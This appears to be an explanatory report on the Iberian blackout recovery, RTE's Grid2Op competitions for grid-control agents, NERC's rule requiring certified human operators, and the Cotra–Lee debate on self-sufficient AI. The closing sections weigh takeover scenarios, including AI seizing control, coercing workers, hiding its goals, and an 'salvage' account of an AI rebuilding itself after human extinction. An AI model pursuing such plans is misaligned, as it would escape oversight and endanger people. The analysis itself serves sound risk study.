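| about 22:00 | Half of e-distribución's customers have power |
| 00:22, 29 April | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
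| about 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |
| 11:00 | 99% of e-distribución's supply is back |

The last two rows don't quite match, probably because Red Eléctrica counted demand on the whole peninsula and Ortiz Noval counted one company's supply.

Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30, but several other attempts failed, including in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from neighboring areas. Rooftop solar was one reason, because panels on a restored line could start feeding in uncontrolled power, which is dangerous for a small island. Telephones also failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the grid operators' own lines kept working.

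Better rehearsal might have restored power hours sooner. Spain's competition regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). According to Digital Substation, the panel proposes mandatory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to a plant's voltage control or protection. It also wants grid operators and important power plants to have telephone and data links that work for 24 hours without the public network.

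### Eight people in the field for each one in the control room

During the recovery, e-distribución had almost 90 technicians in its control centers and about 750 people in the field. Together they carried out around 25,500 operations, such as opening and closing switches. That is an average of about 19 a minute over the 22 hours it took to restore power to nearly all customers.

Ortiz Noval doesn't say how many of these were remote commands. Most were probably remote, but in Andalusia crews had to go to substations that had lost their data link. If all of them were remote, each control-room technician gave one about every five minutes. Had field workers done them all by hand, each would have had to carry out 34, often at substations many miles apart.

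These are the company's own figures for a night when the grid was almost undamaged. After a storm, line workers would also have to replace poles and wires, and tree cutters would have to clear the way. On an ordinary day, e-distribución carries out 450 scheduled jobs on its network, including maintenance and new equipment. If the average job takes two people a full day (a guess), that is 900 people working in the field.

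Field crews matter most if remote control fails during a blackout. All eight organizations in FERC's study said they could restore their grids without SCADA, the system that carries measurements and commands. They would send people to substations to read the instruments, work the switches and report by phone or radio. Recovery would take longer, and the crews would need food, shelter and transport. The organizations described this process but did not carry it out for the study. FERC had also picked volunteers it considered competent, so other companies may be less well prepared.

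While the grid is down, batteries power a substation's controls and data link, so operators can control it remotely only until the batteries run out. FERC recommends backup power that lasts longer than the usual batteries at the substations that a restoration depends on. Spain's transmission grid took more than 15 hours to come back. If the batteries had lasted eight hours, the last substations to regain power would have lost their remote controls about halfway through.

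e-distribución has nearly 1,100 substations. To keep one person at each of them through a recovery of that length, in two shifts, it would need about 2,200 people, roughly three times as many as it had in the field that night. It could manage with fewer by sending them first to the substations on the path from a black-start plant to the next power station.

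## Software that operates a power grid without an operator

Relays and automatic generation control act on the grid without anyone's approval. Operators still decide which lines to switch, when to change a power plant's output and how to respond to an unexpected failure. Between 2019 and 2023, the French grid operator RTE held a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network for software that could make those decisions. The best programs now keep a small simulated grid running for weeks. On real grids, software acts alone mainly on local distribution lines. In transmission control rooms, it mostly advises the operators.

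### A power grid as a game

Each entrant writes a program, called an agent, that controls a grid in RTE's free simulator, Grid2Op. The simulator advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the complete state of the grid: the power on each line, the output of each generator, the demand at each substation and how everything is connected. The agent then chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the resulting power flows.

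The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, rewire a substation, change the output of power plants, or use batteries if the grid has any (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are heavy conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to. If they all use the same busbar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some of them to the other busbar splits it into two junctions, which changes the paths the power takes. This can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost, whereas changing a plant's output means paying its owner.

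A substation with two busbars and *k* connections has 2^(*k* − 1) possible arrangements, because swapping the busbars changes nothing. Ten connections allow 512 arrangements. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) count 203 distinct actions on a grid of 14 substations. The 36-substation grid that RTE used in 2020 had about 65,000.

The agent's main job is to keep lines from overheating. A line's loading is

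*ρ* = power flow ÷ thermal limit.

If *ρ* stays above 1 for too long, the line disconnects, which can start a cascade of overloads. The game ends when any customer or generator loses its connection. The agent can normally change only one substation and one line per step, and then has to wait before changing the same equipment again.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring of the second competition of 2020, held for the AI conference NeurIPS. Each agent was tested on 24 separate weeks. An immediate blackout scored −100, keeping the grid running for as long as it would have run untouched scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. A further 20 points were available for cutting operating costs, but no agent earned any of them.

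### How the winning agents choose an action

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a reward for good outcomes. Few successful agents relied on it alone. Van der Sar and colleagues identify only one, a winner in 2019, that never tried out its actions in the simulator before taking them. Most of the others worked roughly like this:

1. While every line is below a warning level, such as 98% of its limit, the agent does nothing or reconnects lines that have tripped.
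2. When a line passes that level, a neural network ranks a list of a few hundred to a few thousand actions that proved useful in training.
3. The agent simulates the most promising ones on the current state of the grid.
4. It takes the action that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the most room.
5. If no switching action helps, it changes the output of power plants.
6. Once the grid is safe again, it returns the substations to their normal wiring.

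Some agents look several steps ahead using tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. They simulate an action, then possible follow-up actions, and spend most of their computing time on the sequences that keep the grid running longest.

| Edition | Simulated grid | New difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations | First edition, switching and rewiring only | Two winners, both using reinforcement learning |
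| 2020, spring | 36 substations | Planned maintenance | A neural network structured like the grid, with a rule for reconnecting lines |
| 2020, NeurIPS | 36 and 118 substations | Attacks on lines, changing shares of renewables | Neural network with simulation |
| 2021 | 36 substations | Warning an operator before a failure | Fixed rules, a neural network and emergency measures |
| 2022 | 118 substations | 40% wind and solar power | Tree search, with separate control of generation |
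| 2023 | Same as 2022 | None | Learned switching, with mathematical optimization of generation |

The NeurIPS edition drew over 300 participants. Baidu, a Chinese internet company whose team had no background in power systems, won both tracks. On the smaller grid, where a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, Baidu's agent scored 59.26 and the runner-up 46.89. On the larger grid, the scores were 51.06 and 49.32. Every agent failed in nine of the 24 weeks on the smaller grid and in seven of those on the larger one. Nearly all of the nine were in winter, when demand was high, and all seven had large shares of renewable power.

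The contribution of learning is less clear. The runner-up on the larger grid used no learning. It simulated 200 preselected actions and finished less than two points behind Baidu. On the smaller grid, a similar agent came fifth, 18 points behind. In 2022, neither the second- nor the third-placed agent used learning, and the second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning without getting better results.

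### Agents since 2025

Zetto and colleagues have since nearly mastered the 14-substation grid of 2019. They compared agents on scenarios of 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

| Agent | Average share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning (DQN) | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| More advanced learning (PPO), changing generation only | 20.7% |
| The same method, switching and rewiring only | 40.3% |
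| The same method with tuned rewards and added rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search with a simple reward for survival | 98.4% |

A survival rate of 98.4% is still far too low for a real grid. If blackouts come at a constant rate of *λ* per four weeks, the average share of the four weeks survived is about 1 − *λ* ÷ 2, so *λ* is about 0.03, or about one blackout every two and a half years. However, the simulated grid is fragile and lasts less than three days on average if nobody intervenes.

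The best agent was also simple in some ways. Zetto and colleagues got the steadiest training by giving the agent only the line loadings, and tree search without a learned guide needed the least training to do well. They suggest that the agent's performance may come more from the search and the physics than from what the network learns. Their agent still needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the 91.8% agent.

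Other researchers work with large language models. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents an exploratory system in which language-model agents look for electrical violations, such as overloaded lines, and work out remedies using conventional numerical solvers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, cites language-model projects for dispatching power, finding anomalies and scheduling household appliances. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) uses agents for planning studies, where an engineer has time to check the answer. These systems do different tasks from the competition agents, so they don't show whether a language model would perform better than tree search in Grid2Op.

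### What the simulator leaves out

The number of possible action sequences makes large grids hard to search. On the 14-substation grid, with 203 actions available at each step, there are about 8.4 million three-step sequences. With 65,000 actions per step, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁴, and real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. Preselecting actions makes the search manageable but can remove the one action that would have saved the grid. In Zetto and colleagues' tests, the shortest list of actions didn't give the best results.

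In the competitions, Grid2Op also handles some of the operators' hardest work, controlling the voltage and balancing generation with demand. An agent trained this way would have had no practice with the high voltage that led to the Iberian blackout, and the blackout unfolded in much less time than one of the simulator's five-minute steps. By default, Grid2Op doesn't enforce the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be ready for the next failure, although the simulated opponent gives agents a reason to prepare.

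An agent in the competition tests its actions in the same simulator that determines what happens next, but a real control room's model can be wrong. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, evaluated about 33,300 MW of operating data centers. For 77% of that load, grid models could not predict how the sites would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. An agent that relied on such a model could choose an action that the model wrongly showed to be safe.

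On a real grid, sensors fail and data links drop out, so operators use software to estimate what they can't measure. The agent in the game, by contrast, receives the exact present state of the grid.

Rare events make safety hard to prove. If blackouts happen at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that an agent causes fewer than one in 50 years takes

50 × ln 20 ≈ 150 years

without a blackout. A simulator can produce 150 years of data quickly, but they count as evidence only if it reproduces the unusual conditions in which real grids fail. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic decisions in emergencies that were poorly represented in its training data, and that nobody might be able to reconstruct why.

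### Distribution lines that reroute power

Software already acts alone on many distribution lines, the lower-voltage lines that deliver power to homes and businesses. Utilities call these lines "self-healing", although the software only reroutes power and a crew still has to repair the damage. A typical system works as follows:

1. A tree falls on the line, and the breaker at the substation opens. Automatic reclosing fails because the tree is still there, so the breaker stays open.
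2. Sensors at switches along the line report whether they detected the surge of current. The fault lies between the last switch that did and the first that didn't.
3. The software opens the switches on both sides of the fault.
4. It closes the substation breaker, which restores power up to the damaged section.
5. If a neighboring line has enough spare capacity, the software closes a switch between the two lines to supply the customers beyond the fault.

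Suppose a line serves 2,000 customers in four equal sections, and one section is damaged and takes two hours to repair. The table uses these made-up numbers to compare three ways of restoring power to the 1,500 customers in the other sections.

| Method | Wait for 1,500 customers | Wait for 500 customers | Total customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits for the repair | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 240,000 |
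| An operator switches remotely | 20 minutes | 120 minutes | 90,000 |
| Software switches by itself | 1 minute | 120 minutes | 61,500 |

In this example, automatic switching saves 74% of the lost time, but an operator with remote-controlled switches would save about 63%, so most of the benefit comes from being able to control the switches remotely. The benefit is smaller on a hot afternoon, when the neighboring line may have no spare capacity.

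A utility's own figures for avoided outages can also be misleading, because American utilities commonly leave interruptions of up to five minutes out of their main reliability statistics. A utility can therefore count a customer who loses power for one minute as having avoided an outage.

This kind of automation is much easier to trust than an agent that runs a transmission grid. A distribution line has few switches, so engineers can check every combination in advance, and a mistake usually affects a few thousand customers at most. Fixed rules are enough, so the software doesn't need to learn. Crews need a reliable way to block it, or it could switch on a line that somebody is repairing.

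### Advice in the transmission control room

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations in real time but leave the decisions to them (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

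Many of the newer projects don't involve live operation. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. PJM and Google announced a partnership in 2025 to process connection requests faster. After its own experiments with AI, PJM (2024) concluded that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

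Marot and colleagues, several of whom work at RTE, likewise envision the competition agents as assistants for operators rather than as a fully autonomous system.

State Grid of China came third on both tracks of the 2020 NeurIPS competition, and its research institute GEIRINA came fourth. GEIRINA had also helped to develop the competition, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). The results don't show how much State Grid's own dispatchers leave to software, which depends on which commands take effect without a dispatcher's approval. Some Chinese dispatch projects are called "autonomous", but that word doesn't settle the question either, because it could describe even automatic generation control.

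| Software | Where it runs | Acts or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | Real transmission grids | Acts |
| Automatic fault isolation | Real distribution lines | Acts |
| ERCOT's decision support | Real transmission grid | Advises |
| ERCOT's work with MIT, PJM's with Google | Planning offices | Advises |
| Competition agents | Simulator | Act |
| *Grid-Agent* | Simulator | Acts |

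### The rule that requires a certified operator

In North America, a software agent could not simply take over a transmission operator's job. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a binding standard, requires organizations that oversee reliability over a wide area, balance supply and demand, or operate transmission lines to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Anyone without one must work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who bears "ultimate responsibility" for the work.

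Companies must keep shift records to prove they comply, and NERC puts any failure to staff a position this way in its most serious category. A rule that FERC approved in 2010 also requires companies to check that each operator can perform the assigned tasks and to train every operator for emergencies. The rule came with a separate staffing standard for the organizations that oversee wide areas. NERC later proposed retiring that standard, arguing that its requirement for round-the-clock staffing duplicated other rules.

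The certification standard doesn't set how many positions a company must staff, unlike the NRC's 1983 table for reactors. It also doesn't forbid software from opening a breaker. A company could probably automate much of the work and staff fewer desks, as long as the remaining operators were certified. The standard applies only to the high-voltage grid, so it doesn't restrict automatic switching on local distribution lines.

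Most of NERC's cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, according to Energy Central. In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC told the Department of Energy that AI could help keep the grid reliable. NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, a project in which EPRI is developing methods to assess the risks of AI at utilities. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the project's planned framework will define levels of autonomy and corresponding safeguards.

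Government security agencies are more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several allied agencies, warns that models can drift away from the process they represent and that AI can bypass safety procedures. It recommends keeping a person involved in decisions and adding failsafes, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

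### Speed, complexity and accountability

Grid problems that develop within seconds call for relays and automatic voltage control, which engineers can design and test without machine learning. NERC has seen large computing sites cut their demand or make it swing within seconds, which leaves "little or no room for real-time responses", according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026). Supporters of more autonomy argue that people are too slow, but an agent that acts every five minutes would also be too slow for these problems.

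The grid's growing complexity is a better argument for learned agents. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable power sources falls by about 40%. Operators often rely on experience because simulating every option takes too long. In the NeurIPS competition, Baidu's agent found sequences of up to six substation changes, and State Grid's used sequences of up to 15. Few operators would find such a sequence in time, but if software proposed one, they could simulate and approve it within minutes.

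Full autonomy would save those minutes, but it would no longer be clear who was responsible for a mistake. Today a certified operator answers for the commands given at the desk. If an agent caused a blackout, the grid company, the software's developer and the supplier of a faulty measurement could each blame the others. Requiring an operator to approve every action would restore some accountability, but not much if the software was right so often that the operator approved its actions out of habit.

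Several agents on one grid could also interfere with each other. In thousands of simulations run by RAND, the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more grid operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond to the unexpected ones. Testing one agent by itself, as RTE's competitions did, would not reveal this problem.

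The 2021 competition tested dividing the work between software and people. The agent ran the grid but could raise an alarm when it expected to fail, and it scored higher if the alarm named the correct area out of three. A limited "attention budget" kept it from raising alarms constantly. The simulation didn't include the operator who would have to respond. On a real grid, the operator would have a few minutes to understand a failing network that software had reconfigured, possibly in a way no operator had seen before.

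## Forecasts of when AI systems could run without people

Ajeya Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep growing without any humans, will more likely than not exist by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance of existing by 2046. They debated the question in Asterisk in 2026.

### Ten years or fifty

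Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed this milestone because people disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means, and some already apply the term to existing models. She studies whether AI systems could take over the world. Self-sufficiency matters to the worst case because AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop running. But Cotra warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, since AI systems might seize control while they still depended on people for physical work.

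She thinks AI systems could run without people within five years. Her forecast assumes that companies automate software and physical work at the same time and that AI becomes much more intelligent. Once AI systems can do every step of their own production, she expects the industry to hand the work over to them within a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and already automates its own research as fast as it can.

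In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines can just barely produce something without people. At parity, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Farming hasn't even reached adequacy, because tractors can't harvest anything without people. Adequacy in producing AI, including the chips and power plants it needs, would be roughly the same as self-sufficiency.

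Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and thinks parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. That puts supremacy in AI research at about 2031, leaving five years for the robots, mines and chip factories. Her forecast for physical work depends heavily on this software forecast, because the resulting AI systems would learn physical skills from far less data. The remaining work would mainly be to deploy them and build enough robots.

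Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He has seen simple robots spread slowly. Six years ago he reported on Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. Once someone builds a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

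If the chance is the same every year, Cotra's 50% in ten years is about 6.7% a year and Lee's 10% in 20 years is about 0.5%. Cotra's yearly chance for the next decade is therefore at least 13 times Lee's. Waiting until 2036 may not settle the disagreement, because Cotra gives an almost 50% chance that AI systems still won't be able to run without people by then. Earlier evidence is more useful, and the two largely agree on what to watch: how many humanoid robots companies build, what the robots can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair.

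### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that these aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. She points to Google DeepMind's progress with robots that cope with small changes in their surroundings.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind, especially the hands. Picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots can use different senses from ours. Self-driving cars, for example, use radar and lasers to make up for weaker vision.

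Microsoft's cable robot had trouble with its gripper and its vision. Robot hands, at least, are improving. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made over 15,000 hands and sells one with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. These company claims don't show how well the hand handles a fiber connector.

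Lee also concedes that good hands may not be essential. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

### Robots that break every week

Durability worries Lee more. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two per charge and needs a repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing but not for repairs, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying, however many the factory can make.

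How much this matters depends on how long a repair takes. If a robot works *M* hours between failures and another robot needs *R* hours to fix it, repairs use up a share of the fleet's working time equal to

*R* ÷ *M*.

If each robot fails every 40 hours and takes eight hours to fix, the fleet loses 20% of its labor. That is a large loss, but the fleet could keep going as long as it had spare parts and repairs didn't take longer than the time between failures. Lee himself says an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use robots that break down once a week.

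His objection is therefore stronger against the spread of robots through the economy than against a robot fleet that repairs itself. It still counts against Cotra's forecast, because companies won't deploy robots that lose money.

As well as humanoid robots, Cotra considers tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which she thinks might come from laboratory research directed by very intelligent AI systems. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but not a bird that lands on a branch.

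### Who would run the chip factories?

Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Lee's reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future systems may learn quickly enough to work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Training on the workers' knowledge requires them to cooperate while they are still there. AI systems could learn by trial and error without them, but existing chips would have to last until the systems succeeded. If restarting the factories took decades, most of today's GPUs would probably fail first.

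Profit gives companies less reason to automate some steps than others. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers. If not, its owner would save only their salaries, and he suspects most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can make, so the gain would come from opening more factories in places where skilled workers are scarce.

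The shortage of qualified staff is a better reason to automate data centers than saving on wages, because technicians' salaries are tiny compared with the cost of a campus.

Collier pointed out that many suppliers further up the chain have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as one AI model can now write code and essays and answer history questions. Lee expects cheap specialized robots to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, such as bringing parts to a robot bolted to the floor. This arrangement could be the most profitable for a long time, and an AI population that depended on it would not be self-sufficient.

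### Keeping a fixed stock of chips running

Without the requirement to grow, the milestone becomes much easier, because robots would only have to maintain what already exists.

Such a population could even grow for a while. Cotra notes that AI systems could make their code more efficient or train smaller versions of themselves, and so fit more copies on the same hardware, until they run out of improvements. If software becomes *g* times as efficient and chips fail at a rate of *r* per year, the number of copies stays above its starting level for

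ln *g* ÷ *r* years.

With an eightfold improvement and the 9% yearly failure rate from the Llama 3 cluster, the period is 23 years. This assumes that robots can move working GPUs from broken servers to other servers. If one failed GPU disabled its whole eight-GPU server, the failure rate would be eight times as high and the period would be less than three years. The robots would also need a stock of spare parts for themselves, the pumps and the transformers.

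### Thousands of people or tens of millions

In another weaker milestone, AI systems run everything but people still do some of the physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough, and Lee answered with tens of millions. The two numbers describe different situations.

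| Estimate | Whose | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions | Cotra, for today's AI systems | Mostly people |
| Tens of millions | Lee, for a society run by AI | People with cameras and earpieces |
| Thousands | Cotra, as a possibility | Millions of robots, with people for the leftover tasks |
| More than thousands, perhaps as many as hundreds of millions | Lee, in reply | The same |

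Lee still disagreed after Cotra explained that she was assuming millions of robots. He argued that miners, loggers and the workers who climb poles to replace fiber have to be where the work is, so even if a robot does 99% of the job at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the last 1%.

Lee's percentages suggest a number between the two. If an AI civilization needed ten million bodies (a made-up figure) and people did 1 to 5% of the work, it would need 100,000 to 500,000 people. Distance could raise the number. Keeping one person on call around the clock at each of 10,000 sites takes 50,000 people, even if they rarely have anything to do. If each person on call could cover ten sites, 5,000 would be enough, but a site might wait hours or days for help. Cotra's figure of thousands is therefore plausible only if most faults can wait that long.

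Cotra cares about the number because a few thousand people are far easier to coerce or recruit than millions. She would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs and track how the count changes.

### What if the workforce disappeared tomorrow?

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an older piece from the research group AI Impacts, argued that a transformative AI (TAI) would destroy itself if it killed everyone before it was able to run without people. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can carry out each step of making new ones.

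AI Impacts argues that even an AI clever enough to learn all this by itself couldn't be sure of its ability without practice. If it practiced making chips or running its own grid, people would be more likely to notice than if it only lied about its goals. It could also persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need a great many of them in many countries. The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term, because one that doesn't might destroy itself along with everyone else.

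Readers objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely have foreseen the problem. One reader expected that even an AI determined to expand would keep some people alive, perhaps for generations, because becoming independent that way would take the fewest resources.

According to the salvage argument, which goes further, the AI could start with almost nothing. In this scenario, every human has died, and a single AI, as capable as a brilliant scientist, runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centers, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last decades if the AI keeps them cool and clean, so the AI would have time to work out how to make new chips. It could use simpler methods than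 today's factories, such as drawing circuits with electron beams. This is very slow, but the AI could make up for that by using millions of machines.

The AI in this story doesn't use the grid, so it wouldn't lose power if the grid failed long before then. Home solar systems usually switch off automatically during a blackout, so its robots would have to rewire many of the panels, a job a good electrician could do.

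A more serious problem for the salvage argument is that a brilliant AI may not be able to run on a single chip or a small computer. An eight-GPU server that draws 10 kilowatts continuously needs about 125 panels of 400 watts, if they average a fifth of their rated output, plus batteries for the night. A model that needs 320 GPUs, like one stage of DeepSeek V3 in the setup that Li and colleagues cite, would take 40 of these servers and about 5,000 panels.

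Two robots are also very few. If each works for *M* hours on average before it breaks, and the other takes *R* hours on average to fix it, both are broken at the same time after an average of

(3*M* + *M*² ÷ *R*) ÷ 2 hours.

With *M* = 100 and *R* = 10, that is 650 hours, or about four weeks. With *M* = 1,000 and the same *R*, it is nearly six years. Robots ten times as reliable would give the AI about 80 times as long to build a third robot.

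Both arguments can be right, because AI Impacts describes an AI that depends on today's grid and workers, while the salvage argument is about a case where suitable robots already exist and the AI can use them well.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, about four times as many as in the first half of 2025. By the end of September, the total for the year had passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

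The exact number of humanoid robots is uncertain. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts over 510,000 a year by 2030.

If companies ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, as Counterpoint expects, and reach IDC's forecast for 2030, shipments will grow by almost 80% a year. At that rate, companies would have built about 20 million by the start of 2036. If shipments doubled every year instead, the total would be about 50 million. Production alone therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's date, although either growth rate would have to last for a decade.

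The work these robots do gives her forecast less support. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% greeted or guided people or worked in shops. Factories got 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts "industrial and commercial applications" at over 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes shows and tour guides. ITHome reports that factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

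Some humanoid robots work in factories. Agility Robotics' Digit handles bearing parts at a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina, and Toyota's Canadian subsidiary deployed seven Digits in April, according to IIoT World. In Nanchang, AgiBot's G2 puts tablets into a testing machine and sorts out the defective ones. Eight of these robots worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

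AgiBot claims a success rate above 99.9% for this job. At 20 seconds per operation, a robot handles 180 tablets an hour, so a rate of exactly 99.9% would mean a failure every five or six hours. Someone has to deal with those failures unless the robot can correct them itself. Factories tolerate few failures because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*.

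All these jobs consist of loading, moving and sorting. None involves repairing machines, the work an AI population without people would need most.

There seems to be no public figure for how many hours any humanoid robot works between breakdowns. The best-documented trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 robot loaded sheet metal for welding. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published by the robot's maker, Figure AI, reports more than 1,250 operating hours with "minimal hardware failures". Figure AI aimed for zero human interventions per shift but didn't share data on whether it met its targets, according to Assembly Magazine. The forearm failed most often. It packs a lot of machinery into a small space, and heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* reports that it suffered from heat.

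BMW was satisfied enough to continue with the next model, Figure 03, which will sort parts into assembly order, according to BMW press officer Benedikt Torka. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that just over 80% of these robots pass their final factory inspection, so the rest need more work before they can start.

"Minimal" could mean three failures in 1,250 hours, or about one every 420 hours, but it could also mean 30 failures in that time. If each repair took eight hours, a fleet would spend 2% of its time on repairs at the lower rate and 19% at the higher one. The fleet could keep itself running at either rate if its robots could replace a forearm, but Figure AI hasn't shown that they can.
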